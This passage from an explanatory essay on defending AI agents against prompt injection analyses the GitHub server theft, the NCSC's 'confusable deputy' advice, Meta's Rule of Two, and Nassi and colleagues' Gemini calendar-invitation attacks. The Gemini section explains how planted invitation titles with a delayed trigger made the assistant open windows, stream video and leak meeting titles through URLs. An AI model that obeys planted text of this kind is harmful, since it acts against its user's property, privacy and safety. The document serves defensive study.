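The trifecta is also better for distinguishing this agent from safer ones. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that removes the tools for writing. An agent whose only tools come from that read-only server cannot open a pull request, so it lacks this outbound channel and counts as safer under the trifecta. The deputy condition, applied to repositories, does not distinguish the two agents, because a planted issue can still lead the read-only agent to access a private repository. Under both explanations, an agent whose credential gives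 access only to the public repository is safer.

Under the trifecta explanation, the remedy is to remove any one of its parts. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode to the server, which hides content in public repositories written by anyone without the right to change the code. This would have kept the planted issue from Claude, but it would also hide strangers' genuine bug reports, a large part of what a public issue list is for. At the same time, GitHub began removing hidden text from issues by default, which would have made no difference to the Pac-Man attack because its text was in plain view.

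Lockdown mode later had its own authority problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* lists a fault in which shared servers ran every user's lockdown queries with the credentials of whoever had signed in first. The software acted for one person with another's authority, much as Hardy's compiler did.

The confused deputy explanation suggests giving the agent authority only over the repository the user named. GitHub already allows this. Its *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a fine-grained token, a credential with limited rights, can cover only selected repositories. With a token for the Pac-Man game alone, Claude could not have read the private repositories, whatever instructions the issue contained. But the user would have to choose a token before each kind of task, and fine-grained tokens lack some features of the older type. Invariant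 Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which has a similar effect and needs no new token. This rule would have stopped the theft, but it would also stop an agent from helping a maintainer trace a bug in a public repository to a private library.

With Microsoft's labels, that maintainer's agent could read both repositories, and the software would block the agent or ask the user for approval only when it tried to post the result publicly. Support in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and does not yet cover every tool. The labels are also less precise when a tool returns several items at once. If a search across repositories finds even one private match, GitHub labels the whole result private, because the model receives everything together and could copy any of it into its next message.

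## The UK cyber centre's advice: treating a language model as a confusable deputy

The repairs for GitHub's server limit what an agent can read or publish, but they do not help the model tell a stranger's request from its user's. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, doubts that anything will ever fully solve this problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, urged security staff to stop treating prompt injection as a form of SQL injection and to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

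### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C noticed that many people with experience in web security assume the two attacks work alike. In both, a system acts on text that should have been only data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

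Sending commands and data separately stops SQL injection because a database treats them differently, carrying out commands and storing data. David C sees no such difference inside a language model. He therefore regards detecting injected text, training models to resist it and marking passages as data as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

He calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for injection.

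### Repairing a deputy and repairing a model

David C accepts that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, as capabilities would have fixed Hardy's compiler. He argues that a language model is different because the risk of confusing it never goes away. Even an agent with a separate capability for each resource would still choose which one to use based on text that strangers had helped to write.

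The word "inherently" overstates the difference. With capabilities, the compiler no longer had to judge requests, and engineers can do something similar for a model by taking away rights before it reads anything hostile. The compiler kept all its functions, but an agent with fewer rights usually can't do some of the work its user wanted.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that the safeguard must be outside the model. The proof compares two runs of an agent with the same request and the same document, word for word. In one run, the document's author has the right to take the action the agent proposes, while in the other the author is an attacker who does not. A fixed rule that depends only on the request and on what the model has processed must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the legitimate one. Even a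 model that understood the document perfectly would fail, because the right answer depends on who wrote it. Developers could identify the author in the model's input, but the safeguard would then depend on the model giving that information its proper weight.

### What the NCSC advises

David C asks designers to start from the worst case, in which an injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct use of the model's tools. A person who lets an agent read her mail and operate her banking app should therefore ask what would happen if anyone who can email her could also use the app.

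He recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever a model outputs. He supports marking outside content as data as an extra layer, because it can make attacks harder. Like Willison, he distrusts filters that block known attacks, and he warns against products whose sellers claim they can "stop" prompt injection. He also advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

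A deterministic safeguard for payments can check whether an agent may make a particular call, given its payee and amount. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none of them checks individual calls this way by default.

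Mellafe Zuvic's program, ScopeGate, makes that check between the model and the tools. It refuses any tool the operator has not listed, any account missing from a list of verified payees, and any amount above a ceiling. It also requires a key that limits repeated payments. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain's normal path changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and ScopeGate refused the identical call. He then tried 48 prepared ways around the check and ran 40 rounds in which another model revised its attacks after each refusal. No unauthorised call got through, and ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless ones. These are small tests of his own program, and he does not claim they prove it would stop other attackers.

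The NCSC followed its post with interim guidance on agents in August 2026. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary, organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, from suggesting steps for a person to carry out to acting entirely alone, and should not rely on the model's built-in safety features. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre also wants sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls. The centre was responding to several incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity" by AI systems. That phrase also covers agents that exceed their task without reading planted text. These agents are not confused deputies, because they are not acting for an attacker, but limiting their actions still reduces the harm.

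### Whose permission counts

Whether "confused deputy" is the right name for an agent depends on whose permissions one compares with the agent's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses those of the authenticated user who started the task. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, so that (s, t) ∈ R means that s may access t. A confused-deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

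(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the framework's example, an employee asks a company agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. The agent answers the question. Hardy's compiler also fits the formula, with the billing file as the target.

An operating-system-wide agent that runs in the user's account has no access that the user lacks, so the two conditions can never both hold. In the GitHub theft, the owner was allowed to read the private repositories. If a planted email leads a phone agent to send the user's savings to a stranger, that is not a confused-deputy attack either, because the user is allowed to transfer her own money.

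The framework classes such attacks as indirect prompt injection, which occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F is therefore harmless, but an email that gets a summarising agent to send out customer data is an attack.

The conditions work less well when a stranger supplies one detail of an action the user did want. In another of the framework's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use the payment method ending in 9876. The framework treats this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But its formula for source violations allows an outside source whenever the action serves the user's task, and ordering the ingredients does. A forged account number on an invoice raises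 the same problem, since the user asked the agent to pay the invoice.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, define the attack more broadly, as injected content manipulating an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. This definition covers both the stolen savings and the GitHub theft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly describes injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) applies the term to an agent with few rights that forges a message, which an agent with more rights accepts as genuine. In every version, a weaker party uses a stronger one's rights, but the weaker party may be the user, the author of some text or another agent.

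The broader definition depends on what someone intended, which software cannot easily check. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells controls for agents, built a broker that compares each call with the authority the user delegated, without relying on the model. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 without it. But an agent authorised to pay invoices in general can still serve an attacker by paying a forged one, without exceeding its authority.

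People who apply the term to personal agents can answer the user-based formula by arguing that the real requester is whoever wrote the text that prompted the action. The user asked for a summary of her inbox, and a stranger asked for the money. With the stranger in the user's place, the formula becomes (author, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R, which holds for both thefts. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt include everyone involved. An action escalates privilege if at least one person whose information influenced it lacks permission for it:

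there is a person u in I(a) for whom P(u, a) is false.

Here I(a) is the set of people who influenced action a, and P(u, a) means that person u may perform a. The user is in I(a), so the salary request counts too.

This answer is convincing when the planted text calls for something the user never wanted, but weaker when she has told the agent to act on the text. An invoice comes from someone with no right to take money from her account, but when she says "pay this", she makes its request for payment her own. A test that considers only whether outside text influenced the agent would treat an honest plumber's invoice the same way as a thief's. To tell them apart, software would need to establish which text worked as an instruction and which only as information, and according to the framework, existing systems can only approximate this.

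The choice of definition determines the fix. If the standard is the user's permissions, the agent should act with those rather than its own. A personal agent already acts with the user's permissions, which are the ones an attacker wants.

### How an agent differs from the compiler

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies three differences between an agent and a deputy in an operating system. The first is that an agent's decisions are probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file whenever someone typed its name, so Tymshare could reproduce the fault, change the system and confirm that the change worked. With an agent, a round of tests without a successful attack is much weaker evidence that a change worked. Attackers can't be sure that an attack will work either, which is why the NCSC expects failed attempts in the logs.

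Authority also comes from more parties than it did with the compiler, which had two sources of authority and a system call that switched between them to solve the immediate problem. A payment by a phone agent may involve the user who asked for it, the company that runs the agent and sets its policy, the agent itself, a second agent that handles money, and a bank that sees a valid login. The review recommends considering two records together, though the bank normally has neither. One records who gave authority to whom, and would show that the user let the agent pay bills. The other records where each piece of information came from, and would show that the account number came from an email.

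Finally, the attacker's request to an agent arrives as content, and it can be anywhere in an email, a document or a tool's reply. The Tymshare user typed BILL where a file name was expected, so the engineers knew exactly which value to check. A mailbox therefore belongs in both of the review's records, as something the agent needs authority to open and as a source of text that may misdirect it. Checking that the agent may open the mailbox doesn't establish whether it should act on what it finds there.

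### Dropping the model's privileges

The NCSC post repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model that reads email from random outsiders should therefore not have privileged tools, because nobody would give those tools to the outsiders themselves.

Taken literally, the rule would give a junior employee's agent the finance director's rights once it read a message from the director. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt avoid this by taking an intersection. If X is the set of people whose text has reached the agent, including the user, then

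Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) is true for every u in X}.

The agent may do only what all of them may do, and each new author can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Suppose a user tells her phone agent to read the plumber's invoice and pay it. At first the agent has read only her words, so X contains only her, and the agent has all 100 of the rights in the earlier example. Reading the invoice in the mail app adds the plumber to X. The plumber has no rights on her phone or in her bank account, so the intersection is empty, and the software blocks the £180 payment. It also stops the agent from saving the invoice in a folder or putting the due date in her calendar. If the rule still allows answers to the user, the agent can tell her the amount and the account number, and she can make the payment herself.

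The rule stops every harmful action the invoice might have prompted, such as sharing her bank statements in response to hidden text or paying a forged account number, but it also stops the legitimate payment.

Changing the order of steps sometimes helps. An agent that must pay the rent and summarise the inbox can pay first, while it still has all its rights, and then read the mail. If it read the mail first, it could no longer pay the rent. But it cannot pay the plumber before reading the invoice, which contains the amount and account number. Giving the invoice to a separate, isolated agent does not help either, because under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule anything that agent produces is also attributed to whoever wrote what it read.

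Older systems had similar trouble. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace their rule to Biba's low-water-mark policy, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data loses the right to change more trustworthy data. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a page by Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, explains that programs then fail unexpectedly because they have lost privileges by reading such data. The lab's solution is to refuse access to the less trustworthy file when opening it would cause such a failure. On a phone, the software could warn the user, before the agent opens the invoice, that the agent will be unable to pay afterwards. This would save her some time, but she would still have to pay the plumber herself.

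The rule also requires knowing who wrote what. Anyone can put the plumber's name on an email, and an agent that works from screenshots may receive a message, a notification and an advertisement in one image. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system, a single input from an unknown author makes the whole context unknown, and the agent is then barred from any action with outside effects. Copying can cause the opposite mistake. If the user pastes the invoice into a notes app that records her as the author, the system treats the plumber's text as hers. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof that the rule holds assumes that authorship records are accurate, and they make no claim about how many tasks an agent could still complete.

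The rule suits an office better than a personal phone. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report, and the update succeeds if both have permission to make it. Likewise, a colleague who can edit the sales presentation can have the agent correct a figure on the slide. If she sends a false one, she has done nothing she could not have done by hand. The agent would refuse a false figure from a stranger, which Microsoft's labels would let through, but it would also refuse a welcome correction from a colleague without editing rights. Hardly anyone who writes to the user of a personal phone has any rights on it, so almost every message would leave the agent with no rights.

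The user could restore the invoice payment by giving the plumber a narrow right, such as one payment of up to £180 to a named account. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe single-use grants of this kind that expire, but their software does not yet enable them. A direct debit is a familiar example of a narrow payment right. ScopeGate instead checks the payment and ignores who wrote the invoice. With the plumber's account on the list of payees and a ceiling of £200, the agent could pay £180 to the plumber but nothing to an impostor's account. It would also pay the plumber an inflated bill of £195. The agent could not pay a new tradesperson until the user added their account to the list, and the list would protect her only if she got the account number from somewhere other than the invoice.

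### The four questions

A phone agent that reads mail and makes payments is a fair test of the NCSC's advice. The worst-case check covers what an attacker could do with each tool, so it predicts that a planted email could divert money. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports a similar warning from the centre, that attackers who exploit an agent could gain the data, services and privileges it legitimately has. The formula based on the user's permissions would predict no harm. The lethal trifecta also identifies this phone as risky, but it explains only how bank statements could leak, not how a payment could be diverted.

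The worst-case check helps people choose between agents, whereas "inherently confusable" describes every language model. For example, an agent that fills in a payment form for the user to approve can do less harm than one that sends the money itself. Under the trifecta, these two agents are equally dangerous if both read mail and can send data out.

A user following Willison's advice would remove one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, for example by blocking messages, links and uploads. But an agent that could make payments would still pay forged invoices. The privilege-drop rule would prevent that but would also block honest payments, while a list of approved payees with a spending limit would allow most regular bills.

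The privilege-drop rule can fail against data theft, however. In the GitHub attack, Claude read the stranger's issue before the private repositories, so losing the rights the stranger lacked would have kept it out of them. If it had read the private files first, the salary would already have been in its input when it lost those rights. It could still have published the salary in a public repository, because strangers may propose changes there. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not present their rule as protection against theft, and they treat disclosure as a separate check. Microsoft's labels avoid this weakness.

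The NCSC's other suggestions suit some users better than others. Monitoring helps a company with staff who read the logs, but the owner of a phone is unlikely to notice a failed tool call, and may lose money before she does. Someone with two bills a month can easily do without an agent, but a firm with hundreds of invoices a week would find that hard. The firm might leave only low-risk steps to the agent, but it would need a way to identify them. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, wants more research on proving deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions really are low risk. He was discussing agents that defend networks, but the same problem arises with invoices. Saving an invoice to a shared folder looks harmless, but it is risky if another agent with the right to make payments reads the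 folder.

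## Calendar invitations that controlled a home: harm without data theft

A forged invoice can cost a phone's owner money without revealing anything about her, and planted text can also harm her through the devices in her home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open a home's windows, switch on a boiler and start a video call. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, tested the assistant in early 2025 as a web app, as a mobile app and inside Google Assistant.

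### How an invitation opened the windows

In Gemini, a central model, the orchestrator, read the user's request, planned the steps and called specialised agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. One of them, the Utilities agent, could open apps and links on an Android phone. As precautions, Google had already ensured that only the orchestrator could start another agent and that each agent returned its output but kept its working text private.

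The attacker needed an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address. He sent an invitation with instructions in its title. Under its most permissive setting, Google Calendar adds events from any sender before the user accepts them. A stricter setting does this only for known senders, but Google warns that it may let other senders know they are not in the user's contacts. The researchers expect this warning to discourage people from choosing the stricter setting.

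The planted text had no effect until the user asked Gemini about her upcoming events. The Calendar agent then returned the event titles to the orchestrator, which put the text in the one context from which Gemini could call every agent. The text instructed the orchestrator to wait for an everyday reply, such as a thank-you, and then call the Google Home agent. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out her schedule, it opened the windows.

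The delay got around Google's rule against agents starting one another, because the Calendar agent only returned text and the orchestrator acted on it later, when the user spoke again. A safeguard that checked each turn separately would have found nothing wrong, since the user's message was polite and the call was permitted.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts. The home was an apartment in Tel Aviv, according to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*. The researchers believe this may be the first time a hacked generative AI system had physical consequences. They filmed their demonstrations but did not report how often each attack failed, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

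### The range of attacks

Nassi and colleagues sorted the attacks into five classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects one conversation. Google Assistant read abuse aloud, and Gemini urged the user to invest in a crowdfunding project the attacker had chosen.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** plants an instruction in the information Gemini saves about its user, where it can affect later conversations.
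- **Tool misuse** turns an agent's own tools against the user. The Calendar agent deleted an event at random, and in another test it added some.
- **Automatic agent invocation** uses text read by one agent to set off another. The researchers opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights this way.
- **Automatic app invocation** opens other apps through the Utilities agent, and it worked only on Android. Gemini opened a web page that started a download and revealed the phone's approximate location through its internet address. It also opened a Zoom link that streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting.

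Attackers could also steal data through the browser. In one test, Gemini added the titles of six meetings to a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to a server the researchers controlled. In another, it sent the subject of an email the same way.

The researchers argued for three of the paper's 14 scenarios without running them. They inferred from the crowdfunding demonstration that phishing was possible, since Gemini could have shown a link to a fake login page just as easily. For disinformation through saved memory, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They proposed a worm that would steal contacts from a victim's email and send each contact the same attack, but did not build it.

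### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. They scored each attack's impact on the user's finances, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. Most of the attacks got the same six: 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for the window of opportunity, 2 for prior knowledge, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user had to do. The average is

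(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which is above their threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

The paper combines impact and likelihood to rate four risks critical: opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and the worm. It rates phishing and stealing meeting details very high. Reading abuse aloud, controlling the boiler, controlling the lights and revealing the user's location are high, and the remaining four risks are medium or low. Ten of the 14 risks are therefore high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

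The researchers scored the safety impact of opening the windows as severe, because a burglar could climb in. Surprisingly, they scored the privacy impact even higher, because someone could photograph the user at home. On safety alone, the attack's overall rating would have been lower, at "very high".

The scores measure how easy an attack is to carry out, not how many people will do so. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, on the demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, describes indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare" but hard to defend against.

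### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In its statement for the paper, Google describes the scenarios as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. It also says that it gave the work high priority. Google extended user confirmation to sensitive operations, including device control and actions that cross from one application to another. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious instructions. Google says that it tested the defences by rerunning the researchers' attacks with many variations.

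Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much a set of defences could lower the risks. They proposed isolating agents from one another, limiting how many could run in one step, and requiring the user's confirmation when outside data had influenced an action. Ordinary code would check text for signs of an attempt to call an agent. They also proposed simulating each session once with the outside data and once without it, and asking the user whenever the results differed.

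With these defences in place, they assumed that an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. The likelihood score then falls to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17, and no risk rates above medium. But their scale counts an attack as "unlikely" only up to 1.2. If preparation took less than a month, its score would rise from 0 to 1, the average would reach 1.33, and the risk rating for the windows would return to high. The researchers estimated these scores and did not test the defences. One of the defences, isolation between agents, closely resembles a precaution that had already failed to stop them.

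Two later attacks suggest that Google's actual defences were easier to get around than that. In one, which SafeBreach reported in August 2025, Gemini wrongly treated a sensitive action, such as operating a smart-home device, as approved by the user. Fadilpašić's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026) reported that the planted text could arrive in notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Google mitigated the attack in mid-November, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report.

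Another attack, from Miggo Security, also used a calendar invitation. When the user asked whether she was free on a given day, Gemini summarised her private meetings, copied the summary into a new event and told her only that the time was free, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026). Miggo's head of research said that the attack bypassed active security warnings despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach work. Google has since added further protections.

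### What each explanation covers

The table compares the demonstrated attacks with the two explanations. The deputy column compares what Gemini did with what the sender of the invitation had a right to do.

| What Gemini did | Rating by Nassi and colleagues | Lethal trifecta | Confused deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read abuse aloud | High | Not covered | Doubtful |
| Deleted a calendar event | Medium | Not covered | Covered |
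| Switched on the boiler or lights | High | Not covered | Covered |
| Opened the windows | Critical | Not covered | Covered |
| Streamed video over Zoom | Critical | Partly covered | Covered |
| Sent meeting titles to a website | Very high | Covered | Covered |

On an Android phone, Gemini had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because it could read private meetings and emails, take in text from strangers and open web addresses. It would therefore have counted as dangerous under Willison's definition, but only because of the risk of data theft.

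The Zoom attack fits the trifecta only loosely, because the private data never passed through the model. Gemini opened a link, and the phone's camera supplied the data. Software that searched outgoing links for private text would have found none. Removing the ability to open links, the trifecta's recommended fix, would still have stopped the attack.

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, makes the same criticism using the example of an insurance claim. A claimant hides instructions in a document, and the insurer's agent approves a €4,800 payout to the claimant's account. No confidential data leaves the insurer, so the attack falls outside the trifecta. Blue41 also describes planted text that makes the agent repeat an expensive lookup until the lookup service blocks the account, which delays honest claims. It concludes that the trifecta covers confidentiality but leaves out integrity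 and availability (whether the system keeps working). Blue41 has a commercial interest in this argument, but Willison has acknowledged the same limit.

The confused deputy explanation accounts for the crossing directly. In the earlier notation, the right to open a window is in U, the agent's merged authority, but not in the calendar's set of rights. The sender could propose a meeting, and Gemini used its own right to control the home on his behalf. Nassi and colleagues call this privilege escalation, but the pattern is the one Hardy named. Google's isolation between agents limited what the Calendar agent could do, but the orchestrator was the deputy because it received the calendar's text and also had the right to call the Home agent.

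An app-by-app check would miss the deleted event because the calendar app has the right to delete events. As with the GitHub theft, a finer comparison shows that a permission boundary was crossed, because the invitation's sender had no right to delete the user's other appointments.

The abuse that Gemini read aloud is harder to classify. Anyone who can send an invitation can already put abusive words in the user's calendar, so the attacker gained no new right over her data or devices, only the ability to make Gemini say those words. Phishing works in a similar way. The researchers rate it very high because people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in an unexpected email, and no permission system treats that trust as a right to be granted.

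### Meta's repair: the Agents Rule of Two

Meta adapted the trifecta to include harm without theft. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, an agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

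A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must have at least some supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta kept the trifecta's untrusted content (A) and widened the other two conditions. It added sensitive systems to private data (B), and it expanded the outbound channel to include any external communication or any change of state (C), which is an action that alters something whether or not data leaves. Gemini meets all three conditions when it reads a stranger's invitation (A), can operate the home (B) and can open a window (C). Blue41's insurance agent also meets all three.

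Miggo's attack shows why it makes sense to put state changes and external communication in one property. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new calendar event, according to Miggo's account in TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, so creating it both changed the user's records and sent the data out. Blocking only web requests and outgoing mail would not have prevented this.

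Meta explains the permitted pairs with a hypothetical email assistant. Spam could contain instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Designers can prevent this in three ways. They can let the assistant read mail only from trustworthy senders, which leaves B and C. They can keep it away from private data and sensitive systems, for instance by running it in a test environment, which leaves A and C. Or they can let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which leaves A and B.

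Meta also describes three other agents:

- **A travel assistant with A and B** searches the web and has the user's personal details. A person must confirm any booking or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself.
- **A research assistant with A and C** browses freely and fills in forms. It works in a closed-off browser without the user's saved logins and gets little private information beyond the request.
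- **An internal coding agent with B and C** can change a company's working systems. The company filters everything it reads by author, and people review data that the filter has wrongly excluded.

The travel assistant's restriction on web addresses would have stopped Gemini from sending out the meeting titles, because Gemini had assembled the address used to send them itself. The restriction would also have blocked the Zoom link, which came from a stranger's invitation.

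### Changing pairs during a session

An agent can sometimes move safely from one pair to another without restarting. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C while it uses the internet, then makes a one-way switch to B, giving up communication when it opens internal systems. This is meant to prevent an attack from completing the path from untrusted input through sensitive access to a harmful action.

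The agent cannot safely switch back, because the web pages it read stay in its context after it goes offline. Those pages may contain planted text, and the context now also holds internal files. If the agent reconnected, the planted text could lead it to send those files out.

Meta's example mentions disabling communication, but the rule also requires the agent to stop changing state. An agent that has read a hostile page and can no longer reach the internet may still delete an internal file. On a phone, an assistant could search the web for a restaurant and then check the user's calendar if it could no longer send messages, open links, alter events or operate the home. It could suggest a free evening, but the user would have to make the booking.

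Saved memory complicates the idea of a fresh session. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of notes on a security blog, mbgsec asks whether a change of state includes the agent's own internal state, and suspects that Meta did not mean it to. The answer matters for the memory attack on Gemini. If an agent reads a hostile invitation in one session and saves an instruction from it, the next session starts with an empty context and loads that instruction, so it is wrongly counted as free of untrusted input. The rule holds only if writing to memory counts as a state change, or if anything saved after reading a stranger's text is still treated as untrusted in later sessions.

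Meta acknowledges that the rule covers only the most serious results of prompt injection, which leaves out milder ones such as misinformation in an answer and, apparently, the crowdfunding advice. The rule also does not protect against spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A design can satisfy it and still fail if the user confirms a warning without thinking. Meta presents the rule as an addition to established principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights it needs. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, especially agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

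### Willison's objection

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, wrote that the one problem with the lethal trifecta was that it covered only data theft, and that Meta's rule "neatly solves this" by adding state changes. He considered the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against prompt injection.

Willison then added an objection to the same post. Meta's diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled every overlap of two "Safe", as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records. He disagreed with that label for the overlap between untrusted input and the ability to change state, because an agent with only those two properties can still do harm without access to private data or systems. He saw no simple fix, since an exception for one pair would complicate the rule.

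Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B could write to and communicate with other systems freely, but only if those systems do not matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

On Ayzenberg's reading, a smart window is a sensitive system, so an assistant that reads invitations and opens windows has all three properties rather than only A and C, even if the window holds no private data. But the designer must then decide which systems count as sensitive before applying the rule. Most people would include a window or a front-door lock, but a lamp is less obvious. Nassi and colleagues gave the attack on the lights a high rating because it is so easy, though they scored its impact as only moderate.

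Ayzenberg's reply is also about security outcomes for the agent's user. A sandboxed agent with an internet connection could still post spam or send abuse to strangers after reading a hostile page. Its user would lose little, but the messages would harm the people who received them. Willison's objection remains valid for those recipients, so "lower risk" is a more accurate label than "safe".

### How close the rule comes to the deputy view

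With B understood this way, properties B and C describe most of an agent's authority, meaning the systems and data it can reach and what it can do to them. Property A means someone other than the user may influence how the agent uses that authority. The rule therefore requires supervision whenever an outsider can influence an agent with significant authority, which is close to what the confused deputy explanation implies.

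The resemblance is clearer in the Chromium rule that gave Meta's its name. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, tells its programmers to combine no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). An unsafe language makes it easier for a malformed input to take control of a program, and a language model's exposure to prompt injection is a comparable weakness. If that exposure counts as the equivalent of an unsafe language, every agent starts with one of the three properties and can add untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. This is close to the NCSC's advice to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote its input.

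The two explanations still treat the invitation's author differently. The Rule of Two classes each input as trustworthy or untrustworthy, whereas the deputy explanation compares each action with what the author could have done. Suppose a user's husband, who also controls the heating, sends her an invitation that asks for a warm house at six. Gemini would not be a confused deputy if it obeyed, because he could have turned up the heating himself. It would be one if it obeyed a request in his invitation for her location or emails, which he can't access himself.

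Nassi and colleagues name a spouse, a boss and a colleague among the possible attackers, and calendar settings are more likely to admit invitations from them than from strangers. A filter that trusts the husband allows both requests, and one that does not trust him blocks both or asks for approval. Only comparing rights can distinguish the requests, but that requires records of who controls what in the household, which the Rule of Two does not need.

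### The four questions

The confused deputy was the only one of these explanations available when the researchers approached Google in February 2025, four months before Willison defined the trifecta. It described the right danger, that an invitation could reach controls its sender did not have. Google's designers had apparently foreseen something similar, since they stopped agents from starting one another. Applying the explanation meant examining the orchestrator, because the individual agents looked well separated. In hindsight, the trifecta explains the thefts of meetings and emails, and the Rule of Two explains both those thefts and the attacks on home controls.

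The trifecta is a poor guide for choosing between home assistants. An assistant that reads invitations and operates the windows but cannot send anything out passes Willison's test, yet a stranger could still use it to open the windows. The Rule of Two rejects that assistant, but it also rejects Gemini on the web if Gemini can read private mail and delete events there. The Android version could do more harm, since only there could Gemini launch other apps. Under the deputy explanation, the Android version is worse because it lets a stranger use more rights.

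A designer following the trifecta would have removed Gemini's ability to open links. This would have prevented the theft through the browser and the Zoom call, but the user would have lost a convenience and the home would have been no safer.

The Rule of Two offers better choices. Removing A would mean hiding events from unknown senders, which would also hide invitations from new clients and would not stop hostile acquaintances. Removing B is hardly possible for an assistant whose job is to read a private calendar. Removing C is more practical, because the assistant could read the calendar in a session that cannot change anything and operate the home in another. That would have stopped the windows from opening. But people do not think in sessions when they speak to a device, so the software would have to start a new session when the user asked for the lights, without carrying over the calendar's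 text.

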